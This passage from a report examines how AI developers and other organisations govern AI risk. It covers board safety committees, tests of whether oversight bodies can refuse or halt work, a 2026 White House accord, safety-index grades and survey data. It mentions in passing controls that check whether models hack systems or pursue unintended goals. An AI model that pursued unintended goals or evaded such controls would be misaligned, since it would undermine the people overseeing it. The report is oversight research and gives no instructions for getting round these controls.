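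A quality unit also depends on honest data. The generic drug maker Ranbaxy was subject to the same rules as other drug makers, but in 2013 it pleaded guilty in the US to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the regulator, and paid $500 million. It is hard to measure how much the rules help because every legal drug maker has to follow them, leaving no comparison group.

### Telling a working structure from a nominal one

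These cases suggest four tests that directors, auditors or outside evaluators could apply to an AI developer's safety staff and committees.

| Test | What to ask for | Sign that it works | Sign that it is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the body ever refused? | Refusals, conditions and delays, with the number of requests | Some refusals cost the company time or money | Approvals only, across many requests |
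| How often did someone overrule it? | Each reversal, with a name and written reasons | A few, all known to the board | None on record, though staff remember some |
| How long does bad news take to reach the board? | Date of the first written warning and the date directors saw it | Days, and before the decision | Directors learn from the press or after an accident |
| Does the emergency stop work? | Results of unannounced drills on real systems | A measured time and a list of faults since repaired | A procedure that nobody has tried |

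The number of refusals means little without the number of requests. If one proposal in ten deserves refusal, a committee that reviews four releases a year has a 43% chance of seeing no bad proposal in two years, so two years without a refusal would prove nothing. But if safety staff decide on 100 requests a year for tools, internet access and internal use, the chance of a year without a bad one is about one in 38,000. Outsiders should therefore ask about both minor and well-known decisions. They should also ask what the company gave up with each refusal, since a company that knew outsiders were checking for refusals could arrange a few that made little difference to it.

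Overruling is sometimes right, and a body that nobody ever overrules may be avoiding difficult cases. But whoever overrules it should have to take responsibility for the decision, as Griffin did. Informal overruling is harder to count. At JPMorgan, traders could exceed a limit and carry on, so nobody needed to overrule the risk staff formally. An auditor should therefore count every waiver, raised limit and ignored alert as an instance of overruling.

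An auditor could measure how fast bad news reaches directors by choosing three past incidents and counting the days between the first message in which an employee described the problem and the day a director read about it. JPMorgan would have done badly. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, publicly dismissed concerns about the London trades as a "tempest in a teapot" on 13 April 2012, less than four weeks before the bank announced a $2 billion loss. The news also has to arrive with enough time left to act. NASA had about two weeks between the foam strike and Columbia's return, so even an accurate report would have been useless if it took a month.

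A drill should be uncomfortable enough to expose mistakes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to train its mission managers, before the shuttle flew again, for emergencies in which they might lose the crew, lacked important facts and had to bring in teams from across NASA and its contractors. An AI developer could similarly order a large training run shut down at three in the morning, without warning the person on duty, and time how long the computers take to stop, which would use a few hours of computing time.

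Passing all four tests wouldn't prove that a company is safe. NASA's managers held meetings, heard concerns and made decisions during Columbia's flight, and they would have told an auditor that the process was working. The tests make it harder for managers to believe this without evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The bank studies could compare dozens of companies over many years. Only about a dozen developers have published a safety framework, and they have reorganised so often that few arrangements have lasted long enough to study. Nobody is likely to estimate statistically how much a safety committee reduces the risk of an AI disaster, at least not before one happens.

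Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk is also limited because it uses share prices to measure what shareholders lose on bad days. A structure that protects investors well may not protect anyone else.

A drug manufacturer's quality unit compares each batch with a specification that regulators have already accepted. AI developers have no agreed specification for a safe model, so a head of safety has to rely on judgement where a quality manager can often cite a measurement. Her decisions are therefore easier to dispute, and a law that copied the drug rules would give her a veto but no standard for using it. This strengthens the case for written reasons and a right of appeal.

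A shuttle also stays on the ground until someone approves the launch, and a batch of pills stays in a warehouse until someone approves its release. A new model may already be in use inside the company before release, so a veto at release would come too late to prevent that use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them.

Regulators can ground Boeing's aircraft or close a drug maker's factory, and specialist investigators examine aviation accidents and publish their findings. No US agency licenses frontier models in that way, so AI companies have to rely more on their internal structure for safety. Boeing's failures happened despite the oversight it was under.

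AI developers have a few advantages over these organisations. They can record nearly everything an AI agent does, which Boeing couldn't do with a worker removing a door panel, and they can rehearse a shutdown for far less than NASA spends on a simulated emergency. They can also copy an untested model into an isolated system and let safety staff attack it for a week without endangering a crew or passengers.

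## How far the leading AI developers have got

In September 2026 six companies promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to make the same four changes to how they check their own models, so they can be compared on those commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Donald Trump also signed it.

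Zuckerberg appears to have been the main author of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Huang helped win support for it and, with administration officials, helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

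Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House lunch but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who didn't, including the heads of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir. Those two companies matter less here because neither is known for training frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon both train large models.

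### What the Accord asks for

The Accord is one page long and has four layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results require action, and what action |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whom the team reports to, and whether it can stop work |
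| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let an independent body assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | How often the directors meet, and what they can order |

This is close to the Three Lines Model, except that the internal team both checks the controls, as internal auditors would, and ensures that problems are fixed, which the Institute of Internal Auditors leaves to management. A company could give this role to its internal auditors or to its existing safety staff, who may have designed some of the controls they would be checking.

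The best part of the design is that the directors hear from both the people who run the controls and the people who check them, which gives the committee a chance to notice when their accounts differ.

However, none of the layers gives anyone the right to refuse a release. The closest they come is the committee's duty to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A determined committee could take that as authority to hold a model until the company has repaired it, but an executive could also promise a repair two weeks after launch and call the problem remediated. The National Law Review notes that the Accord doesn't prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

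The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and no agency supervises it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Other laws could still apply to a company that lied about keeping its promise. For example, a listed company that falsely told investors it had an independent audit might face a fraud claim. A company that never hired an auditor and said nothing about it would probably face no penalty.

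At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had already made a similar promise to assign roles, responsibilities and resources for managing severe risks. The Accord is more specific, in that anyone can check whether a company has a board committee, while "responsibilities" could mean almost anything.

### The deadlines

The Accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns.

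| Deadline | What should have happened | How firmly the companies promised it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has formed an internal team and hired an external auditor | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Each has announced a process for putting in place controls on how its models behave | They agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Each has minimum internal standards for its controls | They "committed" |
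| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee has met to review compliance with the Accord | They "will aim" to do it |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. Deadlines make it harder for a company to let its commitments slip. But the weakest promise concerns the directors, the only people in the scheme with authority over the chief executive.

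Oddly, companies must also hire their auditors a month before they are required to have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company met them without telling the public much about whether its models are safe. The Accord commits the companies to meeting regularly to agree on shared standards. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might eventually supply them, but probably not by January.

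By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have done most of what the first deadline requires on bringing in outsiders. METR has six people with access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic is also paying Accenture's evaluation business. OpenAI has announced arrangements with four organisations. It is less clear whether all of these count. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", while the White House's December statement mentions only an external auditor. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it has not been hired in the usual sense.

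Both companies also have a board-level safety committee, but neither is known to have met about the Accord. For the other four, the reports of the December meeting name no auditors or committee members. None of the deadlines had passed, so this isn't evidence that any company has broken its word, but it left the four with less than a month, over the Christmas holidays, to find auditors. Very few people are qualified to do the work, and most of them already work with Anthropic or OpenAI.

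The government may look at the results soon afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. The report could cover which companies kept to the timetable, although that isn't its stated purpose. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a poor result in January would strengthen the case for doing that.

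### What the 2026 index found

The Accord covers only promises. The most recent outside comparison of what companies had already done is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies, but not Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon.

The institute's staff collected public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave the companies letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

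Two of the six areas bear on internal structure.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff feel able to use it. The fourth concerns the company's legal structure and whether that puts safety ahead of profit. A company could therefore get a respectable grade with an excellent whistleblowing policy, even if its chief executive makes every decision alone. Who owns a risk and who oversees it is instead one of four indicators in the safety framework grade.

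The institute also acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies disclose, can't verify their claims, and may undervalue things that leave few documents, such as safety culture. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so Anthropic's B might reflect general agreement, or one reviewer's A and another's C.

The index isn't entirely neutral either. One of its information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This doesn't affect the governance grades, but it shows that the institute has a position on whether these companies should be building such systems.

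Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, also put Anthropic first, though with only about a third of the available marks. This gives some support to the first rating's order, but the two ratings aren't fully independent because both rest mainly on what companies publish. They agree more on who is ahead than on how far anyone has got, since a B sounds much better than a third of the marks.

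Three of the reviewers' findings concern who makes decisions. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would deal with the chief executive's conflict of interest, but nobody could then overrule the managers in that group. Letting the chief executive appeal to the directors would be better. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. They could do this because the people bound by the pledges could also rewrite them.

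### Google

Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's board oversees it. In 2025 a shareholder lawsuit led Alphabet to reorganise how its board oversees the company. The shareholders argued that Alphabet's directors and executives had exposed it to years of antitrust trouble. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. It also agreed to move responsibility for risk and compliance from the audit committee to a separate board committee, and to create a group of senior executives who report to Pichai on regulatory matters. The new arrangements must last at least four years.

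The $50 million a year is small for Alphabet, which took in that much roughly every 75 minutes in 2024. The committee is more important, because it exists under a legal settlement that management can't quietly drop. It shows that shareholder lawsuits can change a developer's structure even when no court decides who was right.

It is unclear whether this committee will ever examine a dangerous model. The suit was about competition law, and the new committee oversees legal compliance. But SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since made some AI risks a matter of compliance. A director on the committee could reasonably ask whether Google had followed its own published safety framework, but would have less reason to ask whether the framework was any good.

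Below the board, Google has several governance bodies, and it is unclear which of them makes the decisions. The February 2025 version of its framework listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the plan for a model that had reached a warning level. The index still recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. But it credits the company with extending its framework to cover internal deployment and models that pursue unintended goals.

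### Meta

Since 2020, Meta has had a structure similar to the Accord's for privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company $5 billion and imposed an order on it. The order requires an independent privacy committee on the board, and only a supermajority of directors can remove its members. It also requires compliance officers whom only that committee can dismiss, and an independent assessor who examines the privacy programme every two years. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company complies, and he could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

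The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted has equivalents for most of this but leaves out the protection against dismissal, the personal certificate and the regulator. Those parts matter at Meta because Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes and can replace the directors who oversee him.

The order didn't guarantee that Meta would comply. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking it and said that the independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusation. Still, the assessor's findings reached the FTC, which could act on them. Under the Accord, an auditor would report such findings to a committee of Meta's directors, and Meta wouldn't have to tell anyone else.

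Meta moved up from sixth to fourth place in the index, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework. The index's recommendations include a way of auditing that framework. They also say that Meta's treatment of critics, including its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, did not match its whistleblowing policy, which the reviewers thought reasonable on paper. In the best-known case, an arbitrator in March 2025 barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and an AI researcher at Meta who reads the policy will probably also remember that.

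Meta is also the only large US developer that publicly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. It must still comply with the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which obliged its directors to consider the public good, but the company had given up that status by 2024. It has since become part of SpaceX. The independent committee that the Accord calls for would therefore presumably consist of SpaceX directors, who also oversee rockets and satellites. They have some experience with dangerous technology, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to license SpaceX's launches, and NASA has to agree before its astronauts fly. The directors would have no similar outside body to rely on for the AI models.

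The index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and finds nothing in the company's procedures that connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment. A test could therefore show that a model had crossed a limit without anyone having to act. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index.

Some of this may reflect missing information, because xAI didn't answer the institute's questions for this edition, though it had for earlier ones. But a company with a good safety team could easily correct the record, and the timetable of 3 December gives xAI another chance to do so. xAI has the furthest to go of the six signatories, so an effective internal team would be a bigger change there than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

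### Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon

Nvidia is better known for its chips, but it also trains models and publishes the weights of many of them. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the decision to release matters more than at a company that only sells access. Its published framework sorts models by risk and calls for an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve those in the highest category. The rule is sensible, but it might never apply because Nvidia decides which category each model belongs in.

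Microsoft did not sign the Accord, and may have refused to, but it does have a governance structure. Its February 2025 framework leaves the final decision on deploying a model to executive officers or their delegates, and puts the whole process under internal audit and board oversight. A board committee covers responsible AI alongside environmental and social policy, and a central office writes the company's rules. This is more than several signatories have described in public. As at OpenAI, the weak point is that executives with products to sell make the final decision.

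Amazon's framework, from the same month, sends test results above a critical threshold to the senior vice president whose team develops the model, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. The last two have no product to launch, but the security officer has no published right to overrule the senior vice president, whose own team's work has failed the test. In 2024 Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal for an additional board committee on AI.

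Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, but both have signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose Commitment 8 is much more detailed about who should oversee risk. Meta signed the Accord and refused the Code. The Accord's six signatories are therefore not necessarily the companies that take structure most seriously.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, a French company, came last of the nine in the index. It has published no full account of its safety framework or governance, and its leaders often play down the most extreme risks. It has signed the Code of Practice, but its models may not yet be capable enough for the Code's duties on internal responsibility to apply. Mistral may therefore not yet need a board committee or a risk officer, though it will if it trains a more capable model.

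DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the three Chinese companies in the index, have no published frameworks either, and the reviewers thought their grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. Chinese law requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This puts pressure on what a company releases, but outsiders learn little from it about who inside the company makes the decision.

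A lack of published documents is also weaker evidence in China, where the main audience for a company's safety plans is the state, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Two of the companies also have more safety arrangements in place than their grades suggest. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team in the wider company, which is the beginning of a second line. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and received credit for its handling of incidents and of threats from internal deployment, though it still got an F for governance. One reviewer called its plan to follow government guidance on extreme risks "complete passivity".

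DeepSeek didn't answer the questionnaire and has published almost nothing on these subjects. It may have a careful internal process or none at all.

### The developers compared

The table below shows the highest stage that public evidence supports for each company, on a four-stage scale from announced to used. "Audit" includes outside evaluators and the Accord's internal checking team. "Not disclosed" means that the company hasn't explained the arrangement publicly, and "unclear" means that the evidence is too limited to choose a stage.

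| Developer | Board | Decision rights | Safety function | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Created; power to block a release not disclosed | Created; who wins a disagreement not disclosed | Created | Outside: empowered, under METR's terms. Inside: announced |
| OpenAI | Empowered | Used, but by whom not disclosed | Created, within research | Outside: created, with narrower access. Inside: announced |
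| Google | Created for legal compliance; announced for AI | Created; who can halt a model not disclosed | Created | Announced |
| Meta | Empowered for privacy; announced for AI | Unclear | Unclear | Announced |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Announced | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Announced |
| Nvidia | Announced | Created for the riskiest models | Unclear | Announced |
| Microsoft | Created, alongside other subjects | Created; executives decide | Created | Announced |
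| Amazon | Unclear | Created; the developing team's head takes part | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Created | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's board committee has stronger legal backing than Anthropic's, but most of its members may sit on the board of the company it oversees. Anthropic's trust picks most of the directors, so it would count as empowered if the column measured control of the whole board. Anthropic, like OpenAI, also stopped some of its own training this year, but it hasn't said who made the decision, so it would be generous to count that as anyone using a decision right.

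The claim that organisations have largely not begun is false for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each of which has a staffed body whose work covers decisions about AI. It is close to true for xAI. There is little evidence of the four companies' bodies stopping anything. The only "used" entry in the table is for OpenAI's withheld model, and nobody outside the company knows whether its published process led to the decision to withhold it.

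Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX could each move up a stage in the board column by the end of January if it named three independent directors and the date they met. To move up a second stage, each would need to publish a charter that lets those directors hold back a model, which the Accord doesn't ask for.

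## How far other companies and public bodies have got

Most organisations that use AI will never train a frontier model. A bank buys a model to score loan applications, a hospital gets one inside its patient-record software, and a software firm adapts someone else's model to answer customers. Their mistakes are less likely to cause a catastrophe than a frontier developer's, but they can still lead to a refused mortgage or a missed infection. It also usually costs these organisations less to stop using a model, because they haven't spent billions on training it and can often go back to their old way of working for a while.

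### Redesign at a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses 60 AI systems, but its managers can name only about 20 because the others arrived as features of software it already had. The hospital first needs an inventory that records what each system does, who supplied it and which patients it affects. Staff can find most systems by going through contracts and invoices. They will miss the ones that a supplier adds in a routine update, unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice.

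Each system needs a named owner. For software that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the head of intensive care would be a better owner than the head of IT. The IT department can tell whether the software is running, but not whether nurses have started to ignore its warnings. The owner should be able to switch the software off the same night a problem appears.

Before launch, someone outside the department that wants the system should test it on the hospital's own patient records, because the supplier may have tested it on very different people. If a full review takes five days, all 60 systems would take 300 days, more than one person works in a year. If 12 of them affect treatment and get a full review, and the other 48 get half a day each, the total falls to 84 days. The owners shouldn't decide which systems get the short review, because they have a reason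 to prefer it.

Finally, some person or committee has to be able to refuse a system. A simple way to enforce a refusal is to have the finance department reject any invoice for a system without an approval number. This works less well for free tools and features that come with software the hospital already pays for, so the IT department also needs to block those.

Banks had a head start because US regulators told them in 2011 guidance to keep an inventory of their models and have each model checked by people who neither built nor used it. The regulators recognised that these people need influence as well as competence. A bank that already does this for credit scoring can extend it to chatbots, while many hospitals would have to set up such checks for the first time.

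### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two voluntary documents shape most of this work. *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern contains 19 items on policies, roles and culture, and NIST expects most users to put it in place first. NIST says it is revising the framework.

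The other document, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies to organisations of any size, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

NIST has also published a comparison of its framework with the final draft of the ISO standard, which makes it easier to see how each covers the hospital's four tasks.

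| Task | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A way to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the risks | Records of the data, tools, computing and people that AI systems use |
| Named owner | Documented roles; executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Senior management assigns responsibilities and authorities |
| Review before launch | Testing before deployment; people who didn't build the system help assess it | Impact assessment and testing; internal audits of the management system |
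| Power to refuse | A decision on whether to proceed, without saying who makes it | No requirement that anyone hold this power |

NIST puts the "go/no-go decision" under Map, not Govern, and Manage includes a later decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. In its comparison with the ISO standard, NIST matches this later decision to the provisions on objectives, processes and testing, but not to clause 5.3, which covers authority. According to *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from Advisera, which sells compliance products, clause 5.3 has senior management decide who runs the management system and who reports on how well it works; neither job includes a right to stop a launch.

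The ISO standard requires internal audits and regular reviews by management, and it gives guidance on how staff can report concerns. But the auditors' findings only have to reach the "relevant managers", whereas under the Three Lines Model they go to the board. A company could therefore be certified even if its chief executive launched systems over everyone's objections and the board was never told.

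This flexibility is reasonable because the same document has to suit both a government ministry and a shop with one chatbot, and the shop doesn't need a committee to veto its chatbot. But any organisation, however small, could write down who may refuse a system and who may reverse the refusal, even if the shop's owner might do both.

### What surveys show about authority

Many surveys of AI governance come from organisations that sell help with it. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, worked with Credo AI, which sells governance software, on its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Trustmarque, a British technology reseller whose subsidiary tests software, published *AI Governance Report* (2025). ISACA, an association that trains and certifies IT auditors, published *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026). Schellman, which published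 *Enterprise Reality* (2026), sells the audits it asked about.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | Spring 2024 | 77% were working on AI governance; 39% had a committee that at least discussed AI |
| Trustmarque | 507 senior IT decision-makers in the UK | Published July 2025 | 93% used AI; 7% had "fully embedded" governance; 8% had built it into software development; 19% had no clear owner for it |
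| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security, governance and privacy professionals worldwide | 2026 | 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident; 20% didn't know who would be ultimately responsible for harm |
| Schellman | 525 US professionals who use, secure or govern AI at work | Published July 2026 | 74% thought they could pass an AI audit; 27% called their programme fully mature |

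Trustmarque's 7% depends heavily on what each IT manager understood by "fully embedded", and its page for the full report gives 8% where its press release gives 7%. Schellman asked about full maturity and got 27%. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program* reports that AuditBoard, another software vendor, got 25% for "fully implemented" programmes from more than 400 risk and audit staff in four countries. The true share could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

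Schellman's two figures are also easy to misread. Both come from the same people rating themselves, and a programme can pass an audit before it is fully mature, so the 27% doesn't show how many enterprises are ready for one. The headline of *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) presents it as the share that "actually are" ready.

Surveys of committees give clearer evidence about structure, because a committee either exists or doesn't. IAPP counted any committee "where AI is discussed among other topics", so a group that mostly handles privacy would qualify. About half of the organisations already using AI had such a committee. In Trustmarque's survey, only one organisation in five had a formal governance group that spanned several functions, according to ITPro's *Organizations face ticking timebomb over AI governance*. The difference could come from Trustmarque's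 stricter question, or from IAPP's respondents, who tend to work where somebody already looks after privacy.

The claim that organisations have largely not begun was probably true of most ordinary organisations in 2024 and 2025, if beginning means having a staffed body whose work covers decisions about AI. It may be less true now. By July 2026, 90% of the organisations in Schellman's survey had set aside money for AI governance, but having a budget doesn't mean that anyone has the power to refuse a system.

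None of these figures shows how many committees can refuse. The closest is from IAPP, which asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, and 44% answered that AI governance lacked a clear mandate. Organisations with a committee were less likely to have this problem. A committee may have helped to settle the mandate, or a company with a clear mandate may have been more likely to set up a committee.

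ISACA's question about stopping a system was the most useful, because an organisation that can't say how it would stop one probably hasn't decided who may do so. Only 32% of respondents thought they could stop a system within an hour. The 56% who didn't know may have colleagues who do, but respondents worked in audit, security and governance, and some of them would be consulted during an incident. OpenAI's staff were wrong in September about how a training run would stop. Some of the 32% may be wrong too, if nobody in their organisation has tried stopping a system.

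### Redesigning work without redesigning authority

A Melbourne Business School paper on AI and work says organisations are "under-governing" AI, citing as evidence that about 88% of them deploy it but only 21% have fundamentally redesigned their workflows. The school's announcement of the paper, *Without governance, AI may hollow out leadership pipelines*, doesn't give a source for these figures. They match two surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, taken a year apart.

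The 21% matches McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people in July 2024. It is the share of organisations using generative AI that had redesigned "at least some" workflows. The 88% covers any use of AI and matches the 2025 survey, which McKinsey summarises in *AI at work but not at scale* (2025).

It would be fairer to take both numbers from the 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents said their organisations used AI and 71% said they regularly used generative AI. If 21% of that 71% had redesigned workflows, that would be about 15% of all organisations. The gap between using AI and redesigning workflows was therefore arguably wider than the paper suggests.

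The gap has probably narrowed since. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey classed 92 of them as "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 AI users. Combined without McKinsey's weighting by country, that is about 28% of organisations using AI.

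None of this measures governance. If a bank has AI draft its loan decisions and cuts the process from five steps to two, it has redesigned the work, but authority hasn't changed if the head of lending still decides everything. The hospital's committee is the opposite case, because it can refuse a system even if every nurse works as before. A survey of redesigned workflows would count the bank but not the hospital.

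One practice that McKinsey's 2026 survey associates with high performers is having an office with "the authority to accelerate scaling of AI solutions and remove bottlenecks". A safety review is a bottleneck, so a company that gives one office the power to remove delays and nobody the power to impose them makes refusal harder. The survey also covers whether the organisation has decided when a person must check a model's output, which is closer to governance.

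The 2024 survey also found that the chief executive oversaw AI governance at 28% of organisations using AI and the board at 17%. Respondents named two leaders on average. McKinsey found that oversight by the chief executive was correlated with higher reported profits from generative AI, but this is not evidence that the oversight prevented harm.

Melbourne Business School suggests a simple check of whether junior employees are still learning their trade. Managers choose 15 to 20 of them, turn off the AI tool, and have each one talk through or justify something they recently produced with its help. The same exercise would show whether the people who supposedly review an AI system's work could recognise a bad answer.

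### Mastercard and TELUS

Mastercard is one of seven companies that supplied case studies for IAPP's report, so the account is likely to be favourable. Its privacy and data strategy teams began working together while preparing for the EU's data protection law. In 2022, almost five years later, the company combined them into one AI governance programme with lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists.

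That team screens AI projects from every department, concentrating on those that use personal data or could harm people or the company's reputation. Potentially high-risk projects go to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders chaired jointly by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.

Mastercard has made a real structural change, with staff, a process that projects have to go through, and a senior body above it. The change includes review before launch and a rough inventory, since the team sees each project. But IAPP describes the team and the council as advising departments on how to handle risks, not as refusing projects. Of the four stages, Mastercard's council has reached "created". To count as "empowered", it would need a rule that a project can't go live without its approval.

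TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, spreads the work more widely. Executives appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, who help colleagues submit impact assessments. Any employee can join a "Purple Team" that attacks new AI tools and suggests fixes before the tools reach staff or customers. IAPP says this reassures people that TELUS won't release a tool until it has proved safe. IAPP doesn't say who decides whether a tool is safe enough, and a tester who finds a fault may have no power to insist on a fix.

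### Chief AI officers in the US government

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, required each US federal agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. It also required the 24 largest to set up an AI governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept both the officers and the boards. This is encouraging, because the two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy, and OMB can change such a memo without asking Congress.

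The 2025 memo also set rules for "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, have a person oversee it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that failed the rules, even if nobody stepped in to stop it.

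The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, with written reasons and a report to OMB. The officer is also responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency. Many agencies gave the title to someone who already had a full-time job, such as the chief information officer, who may have chosen the system that needs the waiver. The investigators of the Columbia accident wanted to take waivers away from the people who had a launch date to meet, and an agency could do something similar by letting its governance board approve waivers.

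Agencies publish more than companies. Since a 2020 executive order, most have had to list their uses of AI, and the lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 earlier lists it examined. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided weren't AI. Missing systems are the more serious problem, because an agency that doesn't know it has a system won't test it under these rules.

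On paper, federal agencies have officers, boards and a binding rule that can stop a system, which is more than Mastercard describes. A list of the systems each agency switched off at the April 2026 deadline, alongside the waivers its chief AI officer granted instead, would show whether agencies use that rule.

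## Why the work has lagged behind laws and policy documents

US federal agencies have chief AI officers because a White House memo required them to. Nobody has given a comparable order to the companies that build frontier models, although California, New York and the EU have passed laws about those models, and the companies have written hundreds of pages about their own safety.

Work on reorganising AI developers may have lagged behind laws and policy documents for several reasons. Outsiders can read a company's policies but can't see who reports to whom. Executives would have to give up power to people they appointed. Internal checks slow a company down when it is racing competitors. Laws require paperwork, and researchers don't have the access to companies that they would need to study anything else. These reasons overlap, but some fit the evidence much better than others.
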